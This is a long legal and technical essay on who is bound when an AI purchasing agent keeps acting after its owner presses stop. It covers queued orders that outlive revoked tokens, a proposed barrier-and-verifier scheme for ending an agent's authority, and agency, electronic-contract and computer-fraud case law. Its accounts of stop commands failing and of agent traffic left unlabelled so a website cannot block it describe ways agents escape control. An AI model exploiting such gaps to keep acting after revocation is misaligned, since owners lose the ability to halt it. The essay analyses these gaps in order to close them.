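The figures so far measure the time until a credential stops working, but an agent can hand over work that no longer needs its credential. Suppose that at 11:58, two minutes before the owner pressed stop, the bicycle maker's agent had also placed a $6,000 order in the supplier's queue for release at 18:00. The supplier's service checked the token when it accepted the order. By 12:40 the token has expired and the revocation delay is over. At 18:00 the supplier's software takes the order from the queue and starts production without checking the token again.

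Zhu and Wang designed their method for queued work like this, which can continue after the task is cancelled, the token is revoked and the local program exits. The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has progressed. The system can often discard a task that is only a proposal. Once a service has accepted the task, it may have an entry in a durable queue. A running task may have passed credentials to sub-agents, and a nearly finished one may complete before the cancellation arrives. Zhu and Wang cite tests of agent frameworks in which tasks continued after a cancellation or timeout and some actions ran again.

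One remedy would be to cancel everything the agent started, including its sub-agents and their tasks. This can miss a message that another company has already accepted, and it can also stop work that is still authorized. Suppose the bicycle maker's repair department has its own permission to use the ordering helper, a small program it shares with the purchasing department. Shutting down the helper would cancel the repair department's orders, but leaving it running might let it finish the purchasing agent's orders under a permission the owner has withdrawn.

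Zhu and Wang therefore aim for something narrower, which they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. The "root" is an original grant of authority, such as the owner's permission to the purchasing agent. The grant is quiescent when no service on an agreed list can accept another act that relies on it, and when there is a record of the relevant acts that services accepted before they cut it off. Work under other grants may go on. Reaching this state takes four steps:

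1. The platform retires the grant in a permanent ledger, after which nobody can issue or delegate new authority under it.
2. Each service that performs acts for the agent installs a barrier, which is a rule to refuse anything that relies on the retired grant.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the barrier and what has become of any waiting messages, tasks and reservations.
4. A verifier compares the reports and issues a certificate only if nothing is missing or contradictory.

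A service applies the barrier at the last moment when it can still refuse an order, so the supplier's software would check again at 18:00 and reject this one. This works only if the supplier designed the software to make its final decision at 18:00. If the software treats the order as final from 11:58, the barrier comes too late to stop it, and the report lists the order as already accepted.

Barriers take time to arrive, just as revocations do. If the owner presses stop at noon and the supplier installs its barrier at 12:02, an order that received final acceptance at 12:01 still stands. Unlike an ordinary revocation, the barrier also stops work already waiting inside the service, and the owner gets a list of what the service accepted after the owner pressed stop.

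The reports need careful matching because a message can be in transit between two services. If the sender reports that nothing is waiting to go out just before it sends a message, and the receiver reports that nothing has come in just before the message arrives, both reports are true but the order is still live. Zhu and Wang give every handover a unique number and require the verifier to match each sending with exactly one outcome: acceptance by the receiving service, refusal by it, or expiry.

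The shared helper can keep working on a task if it moves the task, unchanged, to another valid grant in a single recorded step, and that grant is sufficient by itself. An order that either department could approve may therefore continue under the repair department's permission, but one that needs both approvals can't continue once either is gone.

If a service has neither a way to list its waiting work nor a barrier, the verifier can't tell whether work remains. The verdict is then "indeterminate", and waiting longer can't change that to a success. Zhu and Wang argue that no method could do better with the same information, because two services could send identical replies while only one of them still held a late order.

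### What the barrier tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the design with 17 scripted cases. In the main comparison, a separate worker program scheduled an act, received a cancellation request, acknowledged it, and then presented the act to a protected service anyway.

| What happened after scheduling | Result |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | The service accepted the act in both cases |
| Cancellation, and the grant retired at its source | The service accepted the act in the one case |
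| Cancellation, the grant retired, and a barrier at the service | The service refused the act in both cases |

The worker had scheduled the act before any of these interventions, so differences in timing can't explain the results. The barrier also held after a restart and against a program that had opened the ledger before the grant was retired and still had the old version in memory. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records they had altered to hide an error.

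The main limitation of Zhu and Wang's tests is that they used no outside provider, real credential or payment, so more runs of the same scripts would add little. The "service" was a local program, the acts were harmless records, and names such as MCP and OAuth only labelled the kinds of system that the cases imitated. The tests support the claim that a barrier stops scheduled work where a service has one. They don't show how many suppliers or banks could install one, or how many minutes it would take to reach them.

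The proof behind the certificate also assumes that the list of services the agent's work can reach is complete, and that nothing can bypass their barriers. This is plausible for an agent confined to a few company systems, but much less so for one that uses a web browser. South warns that such agents bypass the usual controls on programs' access altogether. Even with a complete list, one service that stays out of contact can delay the certificate indefinitely, which is cautious but may leave the owner without an answer when they need it.

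The bicycle maker's supplier has no barrier that would stop the queued order automatically. Its staff read the owner's notice at 12:25, more than five hours before production is due to start at 18:00. But the ordering software runs on its own schedule, so production will go ahead unless someone thinks to check the queue and remove the order.

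## When does the agent's authority end in law?

The delays measured so far end when a service refuses a credential or a queued order. The owner's legal exposure ends at a point that depends on what people know and can reasonably believe. The American Law Institute's Restatement has one test for when actual authority ends and another for apparent authority.

Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority by telling the agent, even after agreeing not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.11, apparent authority ends when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. The shop owner who dismisses her buyer therefore has to tell both him and the wholesaler.

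Section 3.11 doesn't require a message from the principal. If the buyer suddenly asks the wholesaler to deliver to his home and bill the shop, the wholesaler's belief in his authority may stop being reasonable even though nobody has warned the wholesaler. For a software agent, a failed check or a strange run of orders might have the same effect.

English law reached a similar position in *Drew v Nunn* (1879). Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, recounts how a husband led a tradesman to believe that his wife could order goods on his credit. The husband became insane, and while he was in a mental home, she ordered boots and shoes without paying for them. After the husband recovered, the tradesman sued him for the price and won.

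The three appeal judges gave different reasons. Brett thought the wife's authority had ended. But he also thought that when one of two innocent people must suffer a loss, it should fall on the one whose representation caused it. Bramwell thought insanity short of dementia didn't end her authority. Cotton saw no need to decide whether her authority had ended, because the husband remained liable until the tradesman had notice of his insanity. Cotton's reasoning is the closest to section 3.11.

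Higgins also gives an example that closely resembles pressing an agent's stop button. A collector authorizes a friend to bid up to £75 for a table and informs the auctioneers. The day before the sale, he writes to the friend withdrawing the instruction. The friend bids anyway and gets the table for £40. The collector has to pay because he told only his friend, not the auctioneers, that he had withdrawn the instruction.

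### What counts as notice to a program?

The collector's friend could get notice by reading a letter, but it is less clear what it would mean for a program to have notice. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, agrees with Kleinberger that a program can't be an agent in law, because an agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe obligations. She compares the program to a typewriter or a fax machine. Strictly, then, the bicycle maker's software never had any actual authority for section 3.10 to end.

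A court might still apply the section by analogy, and it would then have to choose the moment when the agent's authority ended. Suppose the owner is on a train with a weak signal and presses stop at noon. The platform receives the command at 12:03. The runtime, the software that carries out the agent's steps, is busy with a long task and doesn't read the command until 12:09. The agent places orders at 12:01 and 12:05.

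If authority ends when she presses the button, the agent had no authority for either order. The main argument for ending it then is that the notice rule protects human agents who carry on in good faith, and a program needs no such protection. Section 3.07 also offers some support. An agent that is not an individual, such as a company, normally loses its actual authority without notice when it begins a process that will end its existence or has its powers suspended. A stop command resembles the start of such a process.

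But at noon the owner's command had reached nobody, and the only record of it was on her own phone. DeMott suspects that in some disputes over apparent authority, the principal had actually authorized the agent but came to regret the deal and denied having done so. A rule that ended authority at the button press would make such denials easier, since a principal could point to a time that nobody else can check.

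Ending the agent's authority when the runtime receives the command fits the words of section 3.10 most closely, and would make both orders authorized. Oddly, though, a program that never processed the command would keep its authority indefinitely, so the principal would be bound for longer if the platform's stop button were poorly built. In the original timetable, the stop command failed to halt the agent. If the runtime never read the command, the agent would still have had actual authority at 12:30, five minutes after the supplier read that it had none.

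Using the platform's receipt of notice as the test avoids both problems. A company can legally have notice, and its log gives a time that the owner can't easily alter. Under this test the 12:01 order is authorized and the 12:05 order is not. But section 3.10 concerns notice to the agent, and a platform is often not the owner's agent either. In *Batzel v. Smith*, which DeMott describes, the court held that a website operator wasn't the agent of a sponsor who had given him $8,000 but had no right to control what he published. A subscriber may have just as little control over how a platform runs its servers.

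The platform's receipt still seems the best of the three moments, but a court that chose it would be adapting the rule. The choice will often not matter to a seller who can rely on apparent authority. It matters more if the agent buys without revealing that it acts for someone else. The seller then has no belief about the principal's consent, so there is no apparent authority, and the seller's claim may depend on whether the agent's actual authority had ended.

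### The program as a tool

Legislation on electronic contracts mostly avoids the problem of notice by treating the program as a tool, so the legal question is whose act its output was. The main US example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has enacted. Section 14 allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments count the acts of a person's "electronic agent" as that person's acts, and give the example of a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information.

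UETA has no express rule for a program that keeps ordering after its owner has tried to stop it. The owner can point to the comment on section 14, under which the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. She had stopped using it at noon, so in her view the 12:10 order lacked her intention. The supplier can reply that she set the machine running and that, under the comments, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results.

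DeMott's account favours the supplier. She argues that agency law treats a program's malfunction, even one its user didn't anticipate, like the failure of any other instrument the user might have chosen. A stop button that doesn't work looks like such a malfunction. But UETA's drafters foresaw programs that act autonomously, not just automatically, and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

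Treating the program as a tool also removes a remedy that third parties have against human agents. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), as Higgins describes it, solicitors continued to defend a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane. The court held that their authority had ended and made them pay the other side's costs, relying on an earlier rule that anyone who acts as an agent implicitly promises to have authority. A supplier can't sue a program for breaking that promise. If the bicycle maker isn't bound, the supplier has to find a claim against the platform or bear the loss. Courts may therefore be more willing to hold the principal to the order.

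The newest legislative model is the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025). UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. The guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action.

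After a failed stop, these factors no longer all apply to the same party. The bicycle maker deployed the agent and would receive the parts, but it has lost control. The platform has more control but doesn't need the parts. The maker's link to the order probably remains the strongest, and under Article 7 an unexpected outcome alone does not defeat attribution. Attribution doesn't settle liability, though, and the guide does not change the law of agency or the user's claims against the provider.

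Article 8 is optional, and could help the owner. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are both met:

1. The party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The second condition will usually not be met until the supplier reads the owner's message. After that it probably is, but the first may still not be. The guide treats information about how a system works as relevant to what its user could expect, while recognizing that the user might not understand it. If the platform's documentation had warned that tokens can keep working for up to an hour after a stop command, the supplier could argue that the owner should have expected further orders. That warning could therefore weaken the owner's position under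 article 8, even though she had told the supplier plainly that the agent was no longer authorized. She would then have to rely on agency law or ordinary contract law, which article 8 preserves.

Businesses can set their own rules by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for the European Law Institute, offers terms under which each party bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. Some versions let a party escape an unexpected outcome if it gives prompt notice. The four terms cover a system's settings, its eligibility, the validity of its contracts and attribution, but not how a party withdraws a system already in use.

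The parties could try to fill this gap by removing the system from their list of eligible systems. The effect would depend on which version of the eligibility term they had chosen. One version puts an ineligible system's orders outside the contract, while another makes the user bear their legal effects and also compensate the other party for any loss. An owner who had signed the second version might be worse off if she removed her agent from the list while its token still worked.

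### Does a live token show authority?

Where agency law applies by analogy, the token may be the supplier's best evidence of apparent authority. The supplier can trace it to the owner's consent, and it specified what the agent could do and until when. The token would be like a letter of introduction, valid until 12:40, that the owner allowed her agent to carry.

The supplier has another argument if a court decides that the token was the platform's statement and not the owner's. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, people who never presented anybody as their agent can still be liable if they carelessly caused a third party to believe in the agency, or knew of the belief and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must justifiably have changed its position as a result, as a supplier does when it cuts metal for custom parts. The supplier could make this argument against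 an owner who knows that the token works until 12:40 and warns nobody.

However, the token proves only what the platform stated at 11:40, and it may show too little about the agent's power to make contracts. DeMott discusses *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), in which a man offered by email to buy old railcars for scrap. His email address used the domain name of Recovery Express, a company that shared its office with his business and had given him the account. He took the railcars away, and his check for more than $115,000 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough, every employee who had one, even a night watchman, could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

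A token is better evidence of authority than an email address because it has a scope. DeMott contrasts business cards and stationery with a job title, which indicates what kinds of things its holder may do. A permission to "create orders" is closer to a title, but it mainly controls which functions of the ordering service the agent can use. The same permission might cover an order for $80 or $80,000, and the owner may never have considered the difference when she clicked "agree".

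The position a principal gives an agent can matter more than any document. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott also discusses, a record company's agent hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with recordings. The company had told him to make their pay depend on each recital's revenue, but he hired them on the usual unconditional terms. The court held the company to those terms. The novelty of the recitals gave the singers no reason to suspect such an unusual limit on the agent's powers.

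By the same reasoning, if a supplier has filled an AI agent's orders for months and the bicycle maker has paid each time, the supplier has good grounds to believe the agent is authorized to place another ordinary order. The token supports this belief by linking the new order to the same agent. A supplier that had only the token and had never dealt with the bicycle maker would have a much weaker case, particularly for a large or unusual order.

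*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer science has developed too little theory about the third parties who deal with an agent, although they are central to agency law. Token standards, for example, help determine whether a service should accept a request, but they don't settle what the company running the service is entitled to believe about the person who will have to pay.

### Should the supplier have checked?

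Suppose the bicycle maker's platform had offered introspection, and the supplier's software had simply not used it.

It is most reasonable to expect a supplier to check for revocation when the check is cheap and the order is expensive. Suppose one in 10,000 orders for custom metal parts arrived after a revocation that the supplier hadn't seen, and the supplier lost $8,000 on each of those orders. Checking every order would save an average of 80 cents per order, and each query would cost a tiny fraction of a cent. For a program buying data records at one cent each, checking would save one ten-thousandth of a cent per record, which may be less than the query costs. Courts don't decide apparent authority by this formula, but it helps show why the answer may differ between metal parts and data.

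Even for expensive orders, the supplier can reasonably argue that it did not need to check whether the token had been revoked. The platform chose a token that services could check on their own and made it valid for 60 minutes, so a supplier that does just that is relying on the token as the platform intended. Wholesalers also do not normally telephone a customer before filling each order from the customer's usual buyer. Requiring a status check for every order would give the principal more protection against a program than she has against a dismissed employee.

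This answer would be considerably weaker if the contract required the check. Section 10 of UETA has a comparable rule for errors in transmission. If the parties agreed on a security procedure and only one followed it, the party that followed it may avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by doing the same. The rule doesn't apply directly, because a late order isn't a transmission error, but it is an example of legislators placing a loss on the party that skipped an agreed check.

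If the supplier did check and got the answer "inactive", its position would be far worse. Blycha and colleagues argue that where a contract requires verification, a counterparty that proceeds after a credential fails the check will struggle to show reasonable reliance. This seems right even without such a contract. Because the answer gives no reason, it may not amount to notice that the owner has dismissed the agent. But section 3.11 depends on reasonable belief, and a supplier that proceeds despite the answer needs some reason to think that the agent is still authorized.

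### A signal that no employee reads

Some platforms can automatically send revocation messages to other companies' computers. Suppose the supplier subscribes to such a feed, and at five seconds past noon a message arrives that the agent's token is no longer valid. A server logs the message, but the ordering software doesn't use the log and the sales staff don't know it exists.

Under Section 15 of UETA, a company receives an electronic message when the message enters a system that the company has designated or uses for messages of that type, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. The rule also covers ordinary email, so if the owner's notice reached the supplier's order desk at 12:05, it would count as received then, even if the staff first read it at 12:25.

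However, the feed may not be a system for receiving this type of message. According to the official comments, a business notice sent to a home email address may not count as received if the recipient has designated a work address for business. A supplier could similarly say that it uses the feed for technical events and an email address for contract notices. The comments also exclude general broadcasts sent to systems rather than individuals, so publishing a list of revoked tokens for anyone to download would probably not be enough.

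Receipt also doesn't determine what the company knows, because UETA leaves the effect of a message to other law. For sales of goods, that law includes the Uniform Commercial Code, another model statute that the states have adopted. Under the Code, notice to an organization takes effect for a particular transaction when it reaches the individual conducting that transaction, or when it would have reached them if the organization had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means maintaining and following reasonable routines for passing on significant information.

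This rule works well for a letter left in the mailroom, but with automated orders there may be no individual conducting the transaction. The sensible adaptation is to ask whether the supplier had a reasonable routine for getting revocations to the software that accepts orders. A company that subscribed to the feed and then let its messages pile up in an unused log would find it hard to show that it had such a routine. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a general rule on what a party knows or intends when a machine acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

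The signal's content also matters. Platforms revoke tokens for many reasons, including routine replacement and suspected theft, and a bare message that a token is invalid doesn't mention the agent's authority. A message that identified the agent and stated that it no longer acted for the bicycle maker would be much more likely to count as notice, even if only a machine read it. The bare message might still matter under section 3.11 if it gave the supplier reason to doubt the next order.

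Agreeing in advance would remove most of this uncertainty. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner already include giving contractual notices among the actions an automated system may perform. Blycha and colleagues would have contracts treat a revocation sent through their proposed registry as notice from the time it is recorded. They accept that binding outsiders in the same way would require legislation.

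### When the credential ends first

A credential can also stop working while the agent's authority continues. If the bicycle maker's token had expired at 12:40 on an ordinary day and the agent had renewed it at 12:41, nobody would think the owner had withdrawn her consent for a minute. An order the agent emailed during that minute could bind her as fully as one sent with a token.

Under section 3.09, actual authority also ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer consent. A human buyer who found all his logins disabled on the same morning might have to conclude this. He could infer little from one failed login, since an outage or a routine change of keys could have caused it.

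The principal can lose money if the agent's access ends before its authority does. Suppose the agent has authority to cancel a standing order for $6,000 of parts, and the deadline is noon. At 11:50 the platform replaces its keys and accidentally invalidates the agent's token. The agent sends the cancellation at 11:55, and the supplier's service rejects it. The principal could argue that the message reached the supplier's system in time and that the agent had authority to send it. The supplier could reply that its system can't process a message without a valid token, so it never legally received the cancellation.

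In some cases the principal can end access but cannot end the authority. The Restatement makes an exception for a power given as security, which someone holds to protect their own interest, such as the repayment of a loan. Suppose a borrower lets a lender sell certain shares if the loan goes unpaid, and the lender uses an AI agent with a key to the borrower's brokerage account. The borrower can delete the key, but unless the two had agreed otherwise, that would not revoke the lender's power to sell, and the lender could ask the broker or a court to restore its access.

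## Does a working login prove that permission continues?

The supplier in the bicycle example wants to treat a working token as evidence that the agent was still authorized. US courts have heard a similar argument, mostly from people who had left a job but could still log in. These cases arise under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

### "Without authorization"

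The CFAA prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Offenders can face prosecution, and victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court interpreted both phrases narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes. A person exceeds authorized access by taking information from a part of the computer that is closed to them, such as a restricted folder. Taking information they are allowed to see doesn't count, even if they do it for an improper purpose. A clerk who is allowed to open the customer list and sells it to a rival has probably broken her contract, but not this law. "Without authorization" applies to outsiders with no permission to enter the computer at all.

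Van Buren was a current employee, so the Court didn't have to decide when an insider becomes an outsider. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, infers from the decision that the CFAA best protects data that sits behind a technological gate, such as a login. A defendant could therefore argue that he is still an insider because his old login still works.

### Two dismissals

A contractor for Toyota argued that his working login proved he still had permission, and he lost. Boggs (2015) gives the facts in *United States v. Shahulhameed*, an opinion for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. On the evening of 23 August 2012, after one contractor accused another of harassment, Toyota told a staffing firm to remove one of the two. A recruiter at the firm phoned Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed and told him that his project was over and that he should not report to work the next day or contact anyone at Toyota.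 He answered, "yes, okay." The recruiter confirmed this by email around midnight.

At 23:56 Shahulhameed's account logged in to Toyota's remote-access system from the laptop Toyota had issued him. The account was connected for just over five hours across four sessions, the last of which ended at 06:55. Some of his changes were tiny, such as replacing a letter "O" with a zero, but they stopped servers from communicating with each other. One of the systems was a website that about 700 suppliers used. Toyota put the cost of its employees' time at $152,070 and paid an outside firm another $35,000.

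Shahulhameed argued that he had been authorized because Toyota left his account active for at least eight hours after the phone call. The court held that the call and the email were enough to end his authorization. It found it unsurprising that Toyota waited until the next business day to disable the account, given the late hour.

The opinion is not binding precedent, and the court had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted him. The charge was causing damage without authorization, a different offence from unauthorized access. But the reasoning is persuasive, because if permission lasted as long as the account, it would end when Toyota's IT staff closed the account rather than when Toyota dismissed the worker.

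The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* describes a more recent case. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. The company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction and dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. They immediately began damaging its systems, and over several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information.

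In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The password charge seems to concern a member of the public's password that he looked up and gave to his brother before the dismissal. The conspiracy verdict is consistent with *Shahulhameed*, but juries don't give reasons, so the verdict adds little to the law on when permission ends.

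### A resignation that nobody answered

Toyota's contractor and the Akhters knew they had been dismissed. In *United States v. Eddings* (Ambro, 2025), the Third Circuit considered an employer that had said nothing. Jude Denis started helping a cancer charity organize a fundraiser on 14 August 2014. She had to read and send email on behalf of a board member, so the charity installed a link on her own computer that opened his account. A week later she wrote that she couldn't accept the job and sent an invoice for a few thousand dollars. The charity did not pay or reply.

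The link still worked, and from 22 September Denis used it to download internal documents, which she passed to a friend, Frances Eddings. Eddings threatened to release them unless the charity paid Denis $150,000 and Eddings a further 25 percent. On 1 October, 41 days after the resignation, the charity disabled the link and went to the FBI. A jury convicted both women, and Eddings appealed.

The prosecution argued that Denis's permission ended when she resigned, while Eddings argued that it ended only when the charity disabled the link. The court rejected both positions by two votes to one and ordered her acquittal. It held that the employer must do something to withdraw permission, but doesn't have to lock the person out.

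The CFAA doesn't define authorization. Earlier in 2025, in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, the same court held that an employee is authorized when her employer approves her admission to the computer. Ambro reasons that if permission comes from the employer, only the employer can take it back, and a resignation is the employee's act. An employer may also let an employee keep using an account after she resigns, perhaps to finish business with a supplier. And since the offence requires intention, someone whose employer has said nothing may not know that her permission has ended.

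Ambro rejects Eddings's position because access and authorization can each exist without the other. A hacker has access without authorization, and an employee who forgets to renew her password may still be authorized even though she can't log in. The CFAA also bans trafficking in passwords, which would make little sense if every working password gave its holder permission.

The court didn't decide whether dismissal by itself withdraws permission, or whether a contract or staff policy could make permission end automatically with the job. It also didn't require a withdrawal to take a particular form, though it suggested that an email might be enough.

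Judge Montgomery-Reeves dissented and would have let the jury decide whether permission had ended by implication. In one of her examples, a celebrity gives a technician her password for a single repair, and eight weeks after finishing the job he logs in again and takes embarrassing material. AI agents, too, often receive access for a single task and may keep it afterwards. The majority could answer that permission for one repair never covered a second login. If it did, the majority's rule would leave the owner to remember every finished job and withdraw each permission.

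A working login is no better evidence of permission when it is borrowed. Ambro recounts *United States v. Nosal* (2016), in which a company cancelled the credentials of three people who had left, and they persuaded a former colleague to lend them hers. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld their convictions.

### When the website objects and the customer doesn't

In all these cases, the company that owned the computer system had also given the permission. An agent that shops on a website needs consent from both the customer, who lends it an account, and the website's owner, who decides who may access the site. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the customers consented but Amazon did not.

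Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Canceling the logins was impractical because they belonged to customers Amazon wanted to keep. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

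In March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably show that the access was unauthorized, whether or not its customers had agreed. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

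The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. At the hearing in June, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Tung suggested a possible analogy in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in. The court took a different view because the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon's computers.

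The court therefore didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal had ended anyone's authorization. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court also only predicted how the claims would fare at trial. Cooley, another law firm, says the result might differ if the AI company's own servers contacted the website. The bicycle maker's agent runs on its platform's servers, so the ruling may not protect that platform.

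Amazon can still set terms for its customers, as the court said in a footnote, and it has since turned to contract law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to change the August ruling on 10 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent broke the terms they had accepted.

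### From computer crime to a disputed order

The bicycle maker's situation is the reverse of Amazon's. By 12:10 the customer had withdrawn her consent, but the supplier, which owned the computer, had no objection to the agent. The supplier had presumably opened its ordering service to the bicycle maker and anyone acting for it. Whether the 12:10 order involved unauthorized access would then depend on whether the agent still acted for the bicycle maker, which is the question the parties want answered.

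The CFAA's requirement of intention is also hard to apply to software. Shahulhameed had acknowledged his dismissal with "yes, okay" before he logged in. A program can't understand a dismissal, and John Hinderaker, another judge in the Amazon appeal, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If the agent is only a tool, the obvious person to hold responsible is its user, but the user here, the bicycle maker's owner, had been trying to prevent the orders. The platform would be a more plausible defendant if its staff knew of the stop command and deliberately kept the agent running, but the failure of a stop button would not by itself show intention.

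Under the rule of lenity, criminal courts also resolve doubts about an unclear statute in the defendant's favour. Ambro relies on this rule as a further reason for acquitting Eddings. It would not favour either side in a dispute between a supplier and a customer over an invoice.

None of these cases involved an innocent seller, which is the most important difference. If Denis had used the board member's account in late September to book a caterer for the fundraiser, then by the Third Circuit's reasoning she would still have had permission to open the account. But under the Restatement, agents can give up their actual authority by telling the principal, so her authority to make bookings had probably ended when she resigned. Even so, the charity might have had to pay the caterer if she still had apparent authority.

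A dismissed buyer who uses his old login to order goods might be guilty of a crime while his former employer still owes the wholesaler for them. *Shahulhameed* is therefore little help to the bicycle maker with the $8,000 order. The man who used the login knew of Toyota's decision, but at 12:10 the supplier did not know of the owner's.

The supplier had read the owner's notice before the $5,000 order. If it argued that it could still rely on the agent because the token worked, it would be making much the same argument as Shahulhameed. However, the supplier is not accused of a crime and may have had only five minutes to act.

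## Who pays when a bank has been told to stop but a session stays open?

Five minutes may be too short for a supplier to act on a customer's notice, but Comerica, a large US bank, had about two hours. In *Experi-Metal Inc v. Comerica Bank*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in June 2011, a customer had told the bank that she had not sent the wire transfers leaving her company's accounts. The bank disabled the company's logins within the hour, but for another 100 minutes it accepted payment orders from a session that was already open.

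The judge in the Experi-Metal case decided who should pay under the law that governs business transfers in every US state. The same law would apply to a company whose AI agent keeps sending payments after a stop command. However, the case did not concern an agent whose authority had been revoked, because the people using the session were thieves whom the company had never authorized.

### Six and a half hours at Comerica

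Experi-Metal, a Michigan company that made custom metal parts mainly for the car industry, had sent only two wires in the two years before 22 January 2009. That morning its controller, Keith Maslowski, followed a link in an email that seemed to come from the company's bank, Comerica, and typed his login details and security code into a false website. The thieves used these to log in and moved money between the company's accounts to fund their own wires. They took $5 million from an account that had been empty that morning, because Comerica's system allowed it to be overdrawn by that amount.

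| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:35 | Maslowski enters his details on the false website |
| 11:30 | The bank JPMorgan Chase warns Comerica about six suspicious wires to Moscow |
| 11:47 to 11:59 | A Comerica employee phones Experi-Metal's president, Valiena Allison, who says the company has sent no wires that day |
| 12:04 | The employee emails Comerica's wire room to recall the wires and stop any more |
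| 12:24 | The wire room flags the accounts so that staff must review each wire before it goes out; an operator approves this at 12:27 |
| 12:25 | A manager disables all of Experi-Metal's logins, but the thieves' session stays open |
| 13:08 | The thieves enter an order for $49,300, which a wire-room employee releases |
| 14:02 | The fraudulent orders end |
| 14:05 | The manager ends the session |

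Disabling the logins didn't end the thieves' open session, and they entered 15 more orders between 12:24 and 14:05. Comerica cancelled or recovered 14 of these, probably mainly because of the hold in the wire room. Like the barriers that Zhu and Wang propose, the hold applied where payments left the bank, so it could work even while the session was open. The order for $49,300 went through only because an employee released it.

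Computerwoche's *Court says Comerica Bank must pay after customer is hacked* reports that the thieves initiated 15 further transfers, which brought them nearly $50,000. Both figures match the court's, but all of that money came from one transfer. The thieves' wires that day totaled $1,901,269, and Comerica recovered all but $561,399. The late transfer made up about 9 percent of that loss.

The court's documents differ on some details. The trial opinion counts 93 fraudulent orders in one place and 97 in another. An earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, puts the call to Allison at about 12:05, but according to the trial opinion it was over by 11:59. Comerica therefore took 19 minutes to flag the accounts after the call according to the earlier ruling, or at least 25 according to the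 trial opinion.

On either account, Comerica had notice as soon as Allison answered its questions, so the notice delay was close to zero. The session kept working for at least two more hours, so the revocation delay was long.

### What the court decided

Comerica could charge the wires to Experi-Metal only if the bank had followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure and had accepted the orders in good faith. Judge Patrick Duggan had already found the procedure reasonable in 2010, largely because Experi-Metal had agreed in its contract that it was. At the trial he found that orders placed with Maslowski's login complied with the procedure because Maslowski was allowed to send wires online, which left only the question of whether Comerica had accepted the orders in good faith.

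In this part of the law, good faith means honesty and "the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Nobody suggested that Comerica's staff had been dishonest, but the bank also had to prove that it had dealt fairly. Duggan held that it had not proved this, because it offered no usable evidence of how banks normally respond to such an attack. Its expert thought the staff had reacted in a reasonable time, but he had no experience with online wires. Experi-Metal's expert failed to persuade Duggan that in 2009 a bank had to monitor its business accounts for fraud.

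Because there was so little evidence on either side, the party with the burden of proof lost. Duggan added that he was inclined to think a bank dealing fairly would have stopped the wires earlier. He mentioned the number and speed of the orders, the overdraft, the foreign payees, the company's thin history of wires and the bank's knowledge of phishing attacks, but not the open session.

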